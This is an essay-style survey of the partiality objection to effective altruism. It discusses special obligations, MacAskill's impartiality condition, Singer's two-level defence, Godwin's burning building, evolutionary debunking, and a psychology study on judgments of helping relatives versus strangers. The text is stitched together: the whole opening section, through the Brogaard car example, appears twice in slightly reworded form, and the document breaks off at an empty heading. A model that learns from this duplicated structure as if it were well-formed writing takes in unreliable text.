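# The partiality objection to effective altruism

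## The objection and the grounds of special obligations

Effective altruism is a research field and social movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, counting everyone's wellbeing equally, and then act on what they find. The partiality objection is that this leaves out what people owe to their own families, communities and fellow citizens. The dispute predates the movement. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person who can relieve suffering anywhere has the same duty to do so as a passer-by has to rescue a child drowning in a pond. Raymond Gastil, an early critic of Singer, complained of the "flatness of his map of obligation and responsibility", and Singer (2004) quotes the complaint in *Outsiders* before trying to answer it.

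Seventeen people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, chose the movement's name in December 2011 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) counted more than 3,500 people who had pledged to give at least a tenth of their income for life to the organisations they think are most cost-effective. Their main concerns were extreme poverty, factory farming and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

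MacAskill defines effective altruism as both the use of evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and the use of those findings to try to improve the world. As a working assumption, he interprets "the good" in terms of impartial welfarism, the view that outcomes are good to the extent that people's lives go well, with everyone's wellbeing counted equally. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5 per cent favoured including welfarism and impartiality in the definition and 25 per cent opposed it.

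He also states impartiality exactly. Take two worlds, A and B, that contain the same people, finite in number. Suppose one can pair each person in A with a different person in B, leaving nobody out, so that both members of every pair have the same level of wellbeing. Then A and B are equally good. A case with a mother, her child and a stranger shows what this rules out:

| | Her child | The stranger |
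|---|---|---|
| World A | 9 | 2 |
| World B | 2 | 9 |

Her child in A matches the stranger in B, since both have a wellbeing of 9, and the stranger in A matches her child in B, since both have a wellbeing of 2. Everyone has a match, so the two worlds are equally good. A mother who counted her child's wellbeing double would score A at 20 and B at 13. The stranger's mother, doing the same for her own child, would score A at 13 and B at 20. On MacAskill's condition, both are wrong to rank one world above the other.

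The condition does not settle whether 9 and 2 is better than 5 and 5, so utilitarians, who add up wellbeing, can accept it, as can egalitarians and those who give priority to the worse off. It excludes any view on which an outcome is better because the wellbeing in it goes to one's co-nationals rather than to foreigners. It does not determine what the mother should do if she has to choose.

### Special obligations and the reasons behind them

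A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people, rather than to everyone, because of a relationship, role or past act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts this with ordinary duties in two examples. If you see somebody slip poison into the drink of the woman beside you at a bar, you have a duty to warn her. Sitting next to her puts you in a position to help, but you owe her the warning because she is a person, and anyone else in your seat would owe it too. Now suppose you promised a friend that you would remind him, whenever he reaches for a drink, that he gave up alcohol for Lent. You have this duty partly because you promised, and another customer would not have it.

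Partiality means giving someone's interests more weight because of their tie to oneself. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, separates the partiality that morality permits from the partiality it requires. For example, you might have to choose between giving two units of happiness to an old friend and five to a stranger. If favoring your friend is only permitted, you do nothing wrong by choosing the stranger, but if it is required, you wrong your friend. Some philosophers accept the permissions and reject the duties, and Shelly Kagan rejects even the permissions, but most people probably believe in both. The distinction matters to the objection because a permission only lets a parent do less than the most good, while a duty can forbid the parent from doing the most good.

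In his lecture *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) describes how strong these duties, which he calls "associative duties", are in everyday moral thought. I must bear greater costs to help my brother than to help a stranger. If both need me and I can help only one, I may have to choose my brother, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent. More controversially, I may be allowed to harm someone, or violate their property rights, to get my child a badly needed benefit, though it would be wrong to do the same for a stranger's child. Scheffler finds no detailed agreement on how far these priorities extend.

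Philosophers express the underlying point by distinguishing agent-neutral from agent-relative reasons. Everyone shares an agent-neutral reason, such as the reason to see suffering reduced. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it, such as a parent's reason to help their own child. Both kinds can support the same act. Suppose Peter could buy Mary a dinner that she would enjoy. Her enjoyment gives him an agent-neutral reason to buy it, and Paul has the same reason if he is equally able to pay. But Peter is Mary's friend and Paul is not, so Peter also has an agent-relative reason. If Paul were far richer, his agent-neutral reason might be stronger than Peter's, but he would still lack Peter's agent-relative reason.

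The two mothers can now agree about the value of worlds A and B, and about everything else, yet each has a reason to bring about a different world. An impartial ranking of outcomes does not supply reasons of this kind.

### What could ground them

The least mysterious source of a special obligation is **a voluntary undertaking**. People who promise or sign contracts choose to owe something to one person and not to others. John Locke extended the idea to whole countries, arguing in 1690 that anyone who enjoys a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws. A. John Simmons has since argued that tacit consent requires people to know that the situation calls for consent, to know how and when to give or withhold it, and to be able to withhold it without extraordinary hardship. Modern states hardly meet these conditions. The account fits families even less well, since no child ever agreed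 to look after its parents in return for an upbringing. If a gradual accumulation of choices also counts as an undertaking, the account fits friendship well enough, but it still excludes siblings.

Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, also argues that promises cannot fully explain special obligations even where promises exist. Brogaard imagines a man with two identical cars who promises one to his wife and the other to his building contractor for the next day, when both have essential meetings. A thief then takes one of the cars. Brogaard argues that the man's promise to his wife can excuse him from his promise to the contractor, but not the other way round, and that since the promises match, the extra weight must come from the relationship. The case is neat, but I doubt it would persuade a determined voluntarist, who could reply that a marriage itself consists of many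 undertakings, while the man has made only one to the contractor.

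## The objection and the grounds of special obligations

Effective altruism is a research field and social movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, counting everyone's wellbeing equally, and then act on what they find. The partiality objection is that this leaves out what people owe to their own families, communities and fellow citizens. The dispute predates the movement. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person who can relieve suffering anywhere on earth has the same duty to do so as a passer-by has to save a child drowning in a pond. Raymond Gastil, an early critic, complained of the "flatness" of Singer's "map of obligation and responsibility". Singer (2004) quotes this complaint in *Outsiders* and then tries to answer it.

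The movement's name dates from December 2011, when seventeen people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, chose it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) counted more than 3,500 people who had pledged to give at least a tenth of their income for life to the organisations they think are most cost-effective. He listed the movement's main concerns as extreme poverty, factory farming and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

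MacAskill defines effective altruism as the use of evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and the use of those findings to try to improve the world. As a working assumption, he interprets "the good" in terms of impartial welfarism, the view that outcomes are good to the extent that people's lives go well, with everyone's wellbeing counted equally. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5 per cent favoured including welfarism and impartiality in the definition and 25 per cent opposed it.

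He also states impartiality exactly. Take two worlds, A and B, that contain the same people, finite in number. Suppose one can match the people in A one-to-one with the people in B so that both members of every pair have the same level of wellbeing. Then A and B are equally good. A case with a mother, her child and a stranger shows what this rules out (leave the mother's own wellbeing fixed):

| | Her child | The stranger |
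|---|---|---|
| World A | 9 | 2 |
| World B | 2 | 9 |

In world A, the mother's child has a wellbeing of 9 and the stranger has 2. In world B, these levels are swapped. Under MacAskill's condition, the two worlds are equally good, because each person in A can be paired with someone in B at the same level. A mother who counted her own child's wellbeing double would score A at 20 and B at 13, while the stranger's mother, doing the same for her child, would score A at 13 and B at 20. Under the condition, both would be wrong to rank one world above the other.

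The condition does not settle whether 9 and 2 is better than 5 and 5, so utilitarians, who add up wellbeing, can accept it, and so can egalitarians and those who give priority to the worse off. It excludes any view that gives more weight to the wellbeing of one's co-nationals. It also does not settle what the mother should do if she has to choose.

### Special obligations and the reasons behind them

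A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people, not to everyone, because of a relationship, role or past act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts this with ordinary duties using two examples. A man in a bar who sees somebody slip poison into the next customer's drink must warn her. He can help because of where he is sitting, but he has the duty because she is a person, and anyone else in his seat would have it too. In the second example, he has promised to remind a friend, whenever the friend reaches for a drink, that he gave up alcohol for Lent. The promise is part of the reason this duty exists, and the other customers do not share it.

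Partiality means giving someone's interests more weight because of their tie to oneself. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, separates the partiality that morality permits from the partiality it requires. Suppose a woman can give two units of happiness to an old friend or five to a stranger. If she is merely permitted to favor her friend, she does nothing wrong by choosing the stranger, but if she has a duty to favor her friend, choosing the stranger wrongs the friend. Some philosophers accept such permissions but reject the duties, Shelly Kagan rejects both, and most people probably accept both. The difference matters a lot for effective altruism because a permission only allows a parent not to do the most good, while a duty can forbid the parent from doing it.

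These duties are also unusually strong in everyday moral thought. Scheffler (1995) describes their strength in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, a published lecture on what he calls "associative duties". A man must make greater sacrifices to help his brother than to help a stranger. If both need him and he can help only one, he may have to choose his brother, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent. More controversially, he may be allowed to harm someone, or violate their property rights, to get his child a badly needed benefit, though it would be wrong to do the same for a stranger. Scheffler finds no detailed agreement on how far this precedence goes.

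Philosophers put the underlying point in terms of agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Everyone shares an agent-neutral reason, such as the reason to reduce suffering. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it, such as a parent's reason to help their own child. Both kinds can support the same act. Suppose Peter could buy Mary a dinner that she would enjoy. Her enjoyment gives him a reason to buy it, and gives Paul the same reason if Paul is able to pay. But Peter has a further reason because he is Mary's friend and Paul is not, even if Paul is better placed to help.

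So the two mothers could agree that worlds A and B are equally good and still have reasons to bring about different ones. These differing reasons cannot come from a ranking of outcomes that is the same for everybody.

### What could ground them

The easiest special obligations to explain are those people take on voluntarily. Someone who makes a promise or signs a contract thereby owes something to one person and not to others. John Locke extended this idea to countries, arguing in 1690 that anyone who enjoys a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws. A. John Simmons has since argued that people tacitly consent only if they know that the situation calls for consent, know how and when to give or withhold it, and can withhold it without extraordinary hardship. Modern states hardly meet these conditions. The account fits families even less well, since no child ever agreed to look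 after its parents in return for an upbringing. If a slow accumulation of choices also counts as an undertaking, the account fits friendship well enough, but it still doesn't cover siblings.

Even where promises exist, they may not fully explain special obligations. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, imagines a man with two identical cars who promises one to his wife and one to his building contractor for the next day, when both have essential meetings. A thief takes one of the cars. Brogaard argues that the man's promise to his wife can excuse him from keeping his promise to the contractor, but not the other way round, and that since the promises match, the extra weight must come from the relationship. The case is not decisive, because a voluntarist could reply that a marriage consists of many undertakings, while the contractor has only one.

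Bernard Williams looked instead to the agent's own life. Some of a person's projects, which he called ground projects, give that life its meaning and give the person a reason to carry on with it. They need not be selfish; on the reading in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, they can be altruistic and can call for self-sacrifice. Raising a child or sustaining a marriage can be a project of this sort. The appeal of the view lies in what it explains about impartial morality's cost. A person who had to drop every such project whenever more good was available elsewhere would lose the things that made acting worthwhile in the first place. (His famous remark that a man who consults a principle before saving his drowning wife has "one thought too many" comes from the same line of work.)

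The appeal to personal projects looks weak as an account of duties, though. Someone whose project is playing the drums may play them when he could be doing something better, but he wrongs nobody if he gives them up, whereas a father who gave up his daughter would wrong her. Defenders answer that joint projects can create obligations between the people who share them. Critics also object that what a father owes his daughter should not be explained by what makes his own life meaningful.

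In later work, Scheffler located the source of special obligations in the relationship. He argued that people have good reason to value some of their relationships for their own sake, and that valuing a relationship in this way is, in part, treating it as a source of special obligations. So people have good reason to see themselves as having those obligations, whether or not they chose the relationship. This matches how people talk ("I have to pick her up, she's my mother"). If the value of the relationship grounds the obligations, the view also explains why a slave owes nothing special to a master. Niko Kolodny has defended a related view, on which love is a way of valuing a relationship. *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?* (Kolodny 2010) examines which ties qualify.

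Suppose the neighbours start a reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town a member. The group is worthwhile, and a resident might have good reason to value belonging to it, but it is hard to believe that she breaches an obligation by staying at home. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006) argue in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* that no relationship has value unconditionally, and that a relationship grounds special responsibilities only if it respects certain moral constraints. This restriction would exclude gangs and white supremacist clubs, but not the reading group.

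Simon Keller objects instead that when a woman pulls her friend out of the water, her reason should have something to do with the friend, and not just with the friendship that a drowning would end. Defenders of Kolodny's view can reply that valuing a relationship already involves valuing the person in it. Keller prefers to ground partiality directly in the individual. On his view, the friend's worth and predicament are the reasons, and the relationship is a background condition that makes them reasons for her. This gets the object of concern right, but it must also explain why strangers, who have the same worth and can be in the same predicament, do not generate the same duties. If the explanation is that their needs give no reasons at all without a tie, the view implies that she has no reason to save a drowning stranger, which is far too strong.

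One repair, developed by Errol Lord and others, treats relationships as intensifiers. Everyone's need gives everyone a reason to help, and friendship strengthens that reason, which can make it an obligation. This view keeps people morally equal and still explains why friends come first. However, it does not easily explain duties that have no weaker version towards strangers. Friends owe each other loyalty, but there does not seem to be a general reason to be loyal to everybody that friendship could strengthen.

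These accounts differ in how far they extend beyond the family. Consent covers any association that people really join, but it covers a country only if something like Locke's tacit consent meets Simmons's conditions. Williams's appeal to projects covers a community or a nation for those who build their lives around one, which most citizens do not. The relationship view naturally extends furthest, but its defenders disagree about where it stops. Jonathan Seglow includes goods that come from anonymous ties between co-citizens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* records, while Chiara Cordelli leaves citizenship out. Brogaard is stricter still and holds that only loving relationships can ground these duties. Keller's view seems a poor fit for compatriots, since almost everyone knows only a tiny fraction of them as individuals.

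Even where partiality towards co-nationals is justified, it may apply in fewer situations than partiality towards one's own children. According to *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, favouring co-nationals often looks unjustified in forced choices such as trolley problems, where favouring one's own child does not. An argument that justifies parents' partiality therefore does not automatically justify partiality among citizens.

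### Two objections to special obligations

In his lecture, Scheffler sets out two objections to these duties without defending or rejecting the duties themselves. He thinks both objections draw on values that most people already hold.

The voluntarist objection is made on behalf of the person who bears the duty. Nobody chooses their parents or their country of birth, and it seems unreasonable for people to have heavy obligations that they did nothing to acquire. One can answer by looking for a tacit agreement, which faces the difficulties already described, or by accepting that some duties are not chosen. Duties to strangers are also unchosen, which weakens the objection somewhat, although a voluntarist will reply that those duties rest on what every person is rather than on an accident of birth.

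The distributive objection is made on behalf of people outside the relationship. Suppose A, B and C start as strangers, each with the same duties to the other two. A and B then join what Scheffler calls the In Group, and so owe each other priority. C's claims on A and B are now weaker than before, weaker than A's and B's claims on each other, and weaker than their claims on C, who has no fellow members to put ahead of them. If A and B find membership rewarding, they already have one advantage over C, and the priority they owe each other gives them another. The result looks worse if they are also richer than C. C cannot fix this by forming a group with other poor people, because the rich would still owe priority to each other.

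C did not agree to the arrangement, so it makes no difference here whether A and B took on their duties voluntarily. A defender of these duties can reply that rewarding relationships need commitments to put one another first, and that morality must allow people such great goods. Scheffler answers on the objector's behalf that this shows at most why the commitments are permissible, not why they create duties, and that C's interests should also be weighed.

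Another reply is that special obligations add to general ones, so A and B owe C what they did before and owe each other more. This works as long as A and B can meet both obligations. When they can't, C loses out, and this happens constantly with money, since a parent who pays for a private tutor cannot spend the same sum on bednets. Many people feel the distributive objection most strongly when citizens of rich countries invoke duties to one another, but Scheffler points out that it applies just as well to affluent families. Effective altruists make an argument close to this objection.

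### The argument against effective altruism

With these pieces in place the partiality objection can take the form of an argument:

1. People have special obligations to their families and friends, and perhaps to their communities and compatriots.
2. These obligations have weight of their own, and are not just a means of promoting everyone's good impartially.
3. Sometimes that weight is decisive: a person ought to help someone close even though the same resources would do more good, on an impartial count, for strangers.
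4. According to effective altruism, a person ought always to do whatever does the most good on an impartial count.
5. So effective altruism is mistaken about what people ought to do in those cases.

Only premise 4 requires effective altruism to be a guide to conduct. To see why, add a world C in which the mother's child is at 2 and the stranger at 10. C differs from B only in that the stranger is better off, so C is better than B. B and A are equally good by the rearrangement condition, so C is also better than A. The mother can agree that C is better than A and still hold that she ought to bring about A, because her reason to look after her child is agent-relative. Her view contradicts the ranking only if we add the claim that she must follow it.

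Singer comes close to adding that. "Living a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can", he wrote in 2015, in a passage MacAskill quotes among earlier definitions. But Singer also sets a lower standard, by which a minimally acceptable ethical life means using a substantial part of one's *spare* resources to make the world better. A mother who puts her child first might therefore fall short of the ideal without falling below the minimum. Believers in special obligations will not be satisfied with that, since they think she has not fallen short at all.

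MacAskill's definition describes a project that people may take up and contains no "ought". He also denies that effective altruism is "a complete account of the moral life". Premise 4 is then false as stated, and his defence against the objection begins there. Many of the movement's members, however, hold something closer to Singer's view. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, open to anyone in the community, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity.

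The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) that effective altruists judge from a "god's eye" standpoint, without any attachments, and that only people with an engaged and developed sensibility can see values. She takes Williams's lesson to be that the detached standpoint hides what matters morally, as well as asking too much of us. She therefore denies that there is a "most good" against which to measure what a parent does.

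## Singer's reply: partiality justified from an impartial standpoint

Singer agrees that parents should usually put their own children first. But he rejects the second premise of the argument against effective altruism, that this duty has weight of its own. He thinks parents are right to favour their children because, and only to the extent that, people in general are better off when parents do so. The dispute over this way of justifying partiality goes back to a 1793 thought experiment about a fire.

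### Godwin's burning building

In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in the palace of Archbishop Fénelon, just after Fénelon had conceived his book *Telemachus*. A rescuer has time to save either the archbishop or a servant. Godwin chose Fénelon, because thousands of readers would learn from the book, lead better lives and improve the lives of others. He would have chosen the same way if the servant were a close relative of the rescuer, and asked, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'?" In the version retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the servant is a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother. In another version, the servant is a valet who may be his father.

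Godwin had another reason for choosing the archbishop. Lamb (2006), in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality*, points out that Godwin thought Fénelon worth more than his chambermaid because Fénelon was capable of a more refined happiness. Effective altruists don't need this reason, since they can count the chambermaid's happiness as fully as the archbishop's and still save him for the sake of his readers.

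The clergyman Samuel Parr attacked Godwin in a sermon in April 1800, arguing that people's strongest and most lasting passions are for those close to them, and that morality should not demand what people cannot give. Godwin replied the following year in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, where he admitted that his book had slighted family affection. People should provide for their wives and children before strangers, he now said, and should do it out of love. But he distinguished the motive of an action from the criterion for judging it, and he kept his criterion that an action is virtuous only if it tends to increase happiness overall.

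Godwin then returned to the fire, arguing that few people would severely blame a man who saved his father without hesitating, even if he should have saved Fénelon, because the same feeling would lead him to do a great deal of good in the rest of his life. Godwin also thought the calculation was now less simple, because the benefit of saving Fénelon had to outweigh the harm of breaking a habit of family love that repeatedly does good. He left open whether it would. He also regretted choosing Fénelon for the example. He thought few readers would have hesitated if he had chosen Bonaparte instead and supposed that only Bonaparte could prevent both despotism and anarchy.

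Some scholars treat this as a retreat from impartiality. Lamb disagrees, and Godwin's reply to Parr supports him, because Godwin still insists there that love for a parent or child must give way to a "paramount public good". Singer, Cannold and Kuhse conclude in *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics* (1995) that the modern debate "adds little" to this earlier one.

### Hare's two levels

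The modern form of Godwin's point about habits is the philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level view, which allows everyday rules to be partial if impartial reflection shows that living by them does the most good. Hare thought that people who tried to work out the consequences of every decision would often get them wrong, because the task is difficult and they are under pressure and personally involved. He therefore thought they should follow principles they know by heart in daily life, and examine those principles in calmer moments at what he called the critical level.

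At the critical level, one judges the practice of parents favouring their own children by estimating how well everyone's life goes if people follow it, counting each person equally, and comparing the result with the alternatives. The burden of getting people to change counts too. Suppose having devoted parents adds 50 units of wellbeing to a child's life, while strangers lose 10 units that a perfectly even-handed parent would have given them. The net gain is 40, so the practice is better than no favouring at all. Now suppose half of the strangers' loss comes from luxuries that add only 1 unit to the child's life. Without the luxuries, the child would gain 49 units and strangers would lose 5, for a net gain of 44, so parents should give up the luxuries and otherwise stay devoted. If strangers lost more than the child gained under every version of the practice, parents should abandon it.

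A practice can pass this test even if it sometimes leads people to do less good than they could. *The Special Obligations Objection*, a defence of utilitarianism, describes a parent who can save either her own child or five others. On the utilitarian view, she ought to save the five. But society is better off if parents love their children intensely, and a parent who does will probably save her own. Derek Parfit used the term "blameless wrongdoing" for cases like this, in which someone acts wrongly from a motive that it is good for them to have.

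### Which ties pass the test

Singer starts from Henry Sidgwick's summary of the duties that Victorians recognised. They believed they owed special kindness to parents, spouses and children, other kin, people who had done them services, friends, neighbours, fellow-countrymen and perhaps members of their own race. Many people once found the duty to their own race as obvious as the duty to their parents. Philosophers now reject it, so in Singer's view they cannot accept a duty to compatriots merely because it feels obvious. He proposes to keep only the special duties that can be justified impartially.

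That conclusion goes further than the example supports. The history of racism shows that people need some check on their intuitions, but the check might not be everyone's wellbeing. Abizadeh and Gilabert's moral constraints on relationships, for instance, already exclude white supremacist clubs without requiring every special duty to promote the general good.

Singer finds good impartial grounds for parents' partiality toward their children, partly because parental love is so hard to suppress. His evidence comes from the early kibbutzim, Israel's socialist collectives. The more radical ones raised all their children together in a children's house and frowned on parents who showed particular affection for their own, but mothers used to sneak in at night to kiss and hold their sleeping children. Suppressing such feelings would require constant supervision and might achieve little beyond making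 parents feel guilty.

The kibbutz story is good evidence that the attachment survives even where a community has organised its daily life against it, but it is not evidence that the children did badly. For that claim, Singer relies on the likelihood that loving parents give better care than paid staff, and on work by Martin Daly and Margo Wilson suggesting that children are at greater risk of abuse from adults who are not their biological parents. Daly and Wilson's best-known findings concern step-parents, so they are rather indirect evidence about trained nursery workers.

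Friendship and love are easier to justify. Very few people can live happily without attachments to particular people. These attachments are partial by nature, so suppressing them would destroy much of what makes most lives good.

Singer defends gratitude because it encourages cooperation. If a woman shares her food when she has plenty, the person she helps can later return the favour or cheat. Cooperators prosper and cooperation spreads where people usually return favours, but cheats do better where they don't. Godwin had excluded gratitude from justice, arguing that a benefactor deserves esteem for helping a human being, not for helping *me*. Singer shares Godwin's impartial standard but reaches a different conclusion because he evaluates the general practice of returning favours rather than each favour separately. He also bases most of adult children's obligations to their parents on gratitude,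 and notes that people usually make an exception for parents who abused or abandoned their children.

Neighbours matter less than they used to. Living close together gives people chances to become friends and help one another, but Singer doubts that suburban neighbours who barely speak have special duties to each other beyond doing what only a neighbour can, such as calling the police about a burglar. The claims of relatives also vary with the relationship. A cousin who suddenly asks for a house loan after decades of silence has no stronger claim than an equally distant acquaintance, unless relatives have a working system of mutual help, as they do in parts of rural India.

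Favouring one's own race fails the impartial test badly. It contributed to the worst crimes of the twentieth century and did little good to offset them. People can also learn to give it up, as many white Southerners did after desegregation. Singer notes that Alasdair MacIntyre, who holds that people inherit obligations from their family, city, tribe and nation, leaves race off his list. He suspects that including it would have forced MacIntyre to admit that people must evaluate these inherited obligations from a standpoint outside them.

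When a relationship can be justified impartially, Singer allows only as much partiality as its benefits require. Parents must give their children the necessities of life, satisfy their more important wants and make them feel loved and protected. They need not satisfy every desire, and in a rich country they should teach their children that other people are in much greater need. Friendship demands less of people's resources when both friends care about strangers. How far parents may favor their children depends largely on which wants count as important. A private tutor, for example, might be a luxury for one child and close to a necessity for another.

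### Compatriots

Robert Goodin has given the best-known impartial argument for putting compatriots first. He defends special duties to them "merely as an administrative device" for carrying out the duties that everyone owes to everyone. A hospital works better when each patient has one responsible doctor than when all the doctors share responsibility for every patient, and Goodin argues that the world likewise works better when each state is responsible for the people in its territory. He accepts that resources should move to states that have too few for their populations.

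Singer thinks this exception applies to the world as it is. In the poor countries he was writing about, $1,000 was three times the average annual income, while in a rich country it would barely support a family for a month. The much greater good that citizens of rich countries can do abroad outweighs any duties they have to one another on Goodin's account. Singer's argument is convincing as long as the money reaches people who need it. Goodin's account can still explain why a government should run its own country's schools and courts, which foreigners would probably run worse.

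Christopher Wellman offers other impartial reasons for caring especially about inequality at home. Such inequality can undermine political equality between citizens and lead to oppressive relationships, and people feel poorer when their neighbours live in palaces. Singer gives these reasons some weight, but he thinks it is more urgent to relieve absolute poverty, in which people lack food, basic schooling and protection from disease.

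In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller bases the duty to compatriots not on efficiency but on the idea that nations are ethical communities whose members owe each other more than they owe outsiders. If he is right, citizens of a rich country have a reason to put one another first even when their money would do more good abroad, whereas on Goodin's account they do not. Miller adds, much as Parr did, that universalism rests on an "implausible account of ethical motivation", because most people need a morality that accommodates their natural sentiments.

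Singer has two answers to the point about motivation. First, outside wars and other crises, few people are strongly moved to help a compatriot simply for being one, so if weak motivation removes duties to foreigners, it also removes most duties to compatriots. Second, a duty requires only that people *can* do something, not that they probably will. Neither answer refutes Miller's main claim, because someone who already believes that shared nationality creates duties will not give up the belief on learning that people often neglect those duties. Singer rejects the claim because it fails his test, so the disagreement is about whether the test is the right one.

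### One thought too many, or too few

Bernard Williams thought that justifying partiality in this way undermines it. In his view, people should visit a sick friend because he is their friend and he is in hospital, and a visitor who first checks that visiting friends is an efficient way to maximise utility has "one thought too many". Singer replies that on the two-level view nobody has that thought on the way to the hospital. People have it at the critical level, where they also discover that they should resist racial loyalty. He says that philosophers who refuse to reflect at that level have "one thought too few".

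This answers the complaint about what the visitor is thinking, but not the one about what makes the visit right. Duties that depend on their effects lapse when the effects change, as they did for the suburban neighbours and the distant cousin. Few people will mind those cases. But if adults could easily shed their parental attachments, and some institution raised children better than parents do, the same reasoning would release a father from his special duty to his daughter. *The Special Obligations Objection* grants that pure impartiality would be better in some imaginable situations, but doubts that they are realistic. Human nature probably won't change in this way, but a believer in special obligations will say that the daughter's claim on her father never depended on that.

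The same article accepts that partiality can be useful without being justified in itself, and that on the utilitarian view one's children are not more important than anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, excludes agent-relative reasons. The two-level view can therefore support a man's loyalty to his friend, but at the critical level he has to regard that loyalty only as a good policy.

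Critics accused Singer of breaking his own rule when he paid for his mother's care at home after she developed dementia. Hare suggested that the money was well spent, because Singer knew his mother and could see that she was well looked after. Singer thought Hare might be right, but added that if the money could clearly have done more good elsewhere, he was wrong to spend it on her. Most defenders of special obligations would find this the hardest part of his view to accept, because they think he would have done wrong by abandoning her.

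Those who think partiality is basic also face a difficulty, which Parfit presented as the Parent's Dilemma. Two parents each have one child and cannot communicate. Each can either give their own child 1 unit of benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child 3. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child gets 1 unit more if that parent chooses the first option, so a partial morality requires both to choose it. If both do, each child gets 1 unit, though each could have had 3. Partialists can add a rule requiring cooperation in such cases. Utilitarians can readily explain that rule because they value partiality only for its results.

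### The evolutionary argument

Anyone who holds that partiality is only a useful practice has to explain why so many people feel that it is something more. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, offer an evolutionary explanation. Creatures that favoured themselves and their kin left more descendants, so people would believe in partiality whether or not the belief was true. They argue that the belief that everyone's good matters equally has no such explanation and may come from reason. Evolution therefore undermines the intuitive support for partiality but not for impartiality.

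Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, accepts these claims for the sake of argument and shows what else they would undermine. The principle that everyone's good counts equally gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. Utilitarians usually start from the belief that suffering is bad, but evolution explains this belief at least as well as it explains partiality. Kahane quotes Sharon Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it relished the feeling of its bones breaking. De Lazari-Radek and Singer must therefore either give up the belief that suffering is bad or find a way to defend it, in which case the evolutionary argument no longer defeats partiality.

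They had anticipated part of this objection. If evolution explains every theory of wellbeing, they wrote, none gains an advantage over the others, and one of them may still be true. Kahane compares this to admiring a cult leader. People who discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them have lost their reason for thinking him great at all, so they should not go back to arguing about *why* he is great.

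A mother could claim to know from experience what she owes her child, much as people might be said to know that suffering is bad because they feel it, without needing an intuition about it. It is hard to see why her experience should count for nothing. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that the belief in impartial benevolence is open to debunking too. These arguments do not undermine Singer's tie-by-tie test, because when he says that parental love is too deeply rooted to remove, he uses evolution only to estimate the harm of trying to remove it. But he cannot easily use evolution to show that partiality is nothing more than a useful practice.

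### How people judge impartial helpers

Psychologists have measured how strongly ordinary people believe in special obligations. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) reports five studies with 1,399 participants in the United States after exclusions. Each participant read short stories and rated the main character. In one story, John sees a stranger moving into a flat down the hall and helps with her furniture. In another, the new tenant is a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In a third, both are moving in and he helps only one.

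When only one person needed help, participants in the first study rated characters who helped a stranger as slightly more morally good (6.27 out of 7) than those who helped a relative (6.07). When characters had to choose between the two, those who chose the relative were rated higher (5.35) than those who chose the stranger (4.91). The gap was slightly wider for trustworthiness (5.37 for choosing the relative and 4.81 for choosing the stranger). Participants favoured characters who chose the relative in all five studies, but they did not reliably give higher ratings for helping a stranger when only one person needed help.

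The fifth study added characters whose jobs require impartiality, such as a professor who receives requests for a meeting from two students, one of them her cousin's daughter. These are the average ratings for moral goodness, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the neutral point:

| What the character did | Ordinary situation | Role requiring impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the stranger instead of the relative | 4.56 | 4.65 |
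| Helped the relative instead of the stranger | 5.33 | 4.30 |
| Failed to help a stranger | 3.81 | 3.32 |
| Failed to help a relative | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Participants rated people lower for passing over a relative, but still above neutral, and they preferred impartiality where the role called for it. The relatives were nearly all distant and out of touch, so the effect might well be larger for a parent or a child. None of the stories involved friends, and results could differ outside the United States.

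John's cousin closely matches the long-lost cousin to whom Singer thinks people owe nothing special. Participants disagreed with him. In the fourth study, they rated characters who chose the relative as having done more to fulfil an obligation (6.27 out of 9) than those who chose the stranger (5.20). Gratitude does not seem to explain the difference, since the cousins had done nothing recently to earn a favour.

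Singer can say that these are the very intuitions his test is meant to examine, and that a survey cannot show they are correct. But if people trust a man less when he helps strangers at his family's expense, Singer has to count that loss of trust against impartial behaviour when reasoning at Hare's critical level. McManus and colleagues suggest that charities may persuade more people by describing the good a donation does for strangers than by arguing that strangers and relatives deserve the same.

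## MacAskill's reply, and how much extra weight partiality can carry

Singer tries to explain parents' duties in impartial terms, but William MacAskill's reply to the partiality objection does not rely on such an explanation. Effective altruism, as he defines it, is a project that people take up alongside the rest of their lives, with no requirement about how much of their lives to give it. Without such a requirement, the project does not conflict with what they owe their families.

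### A project with its own budget

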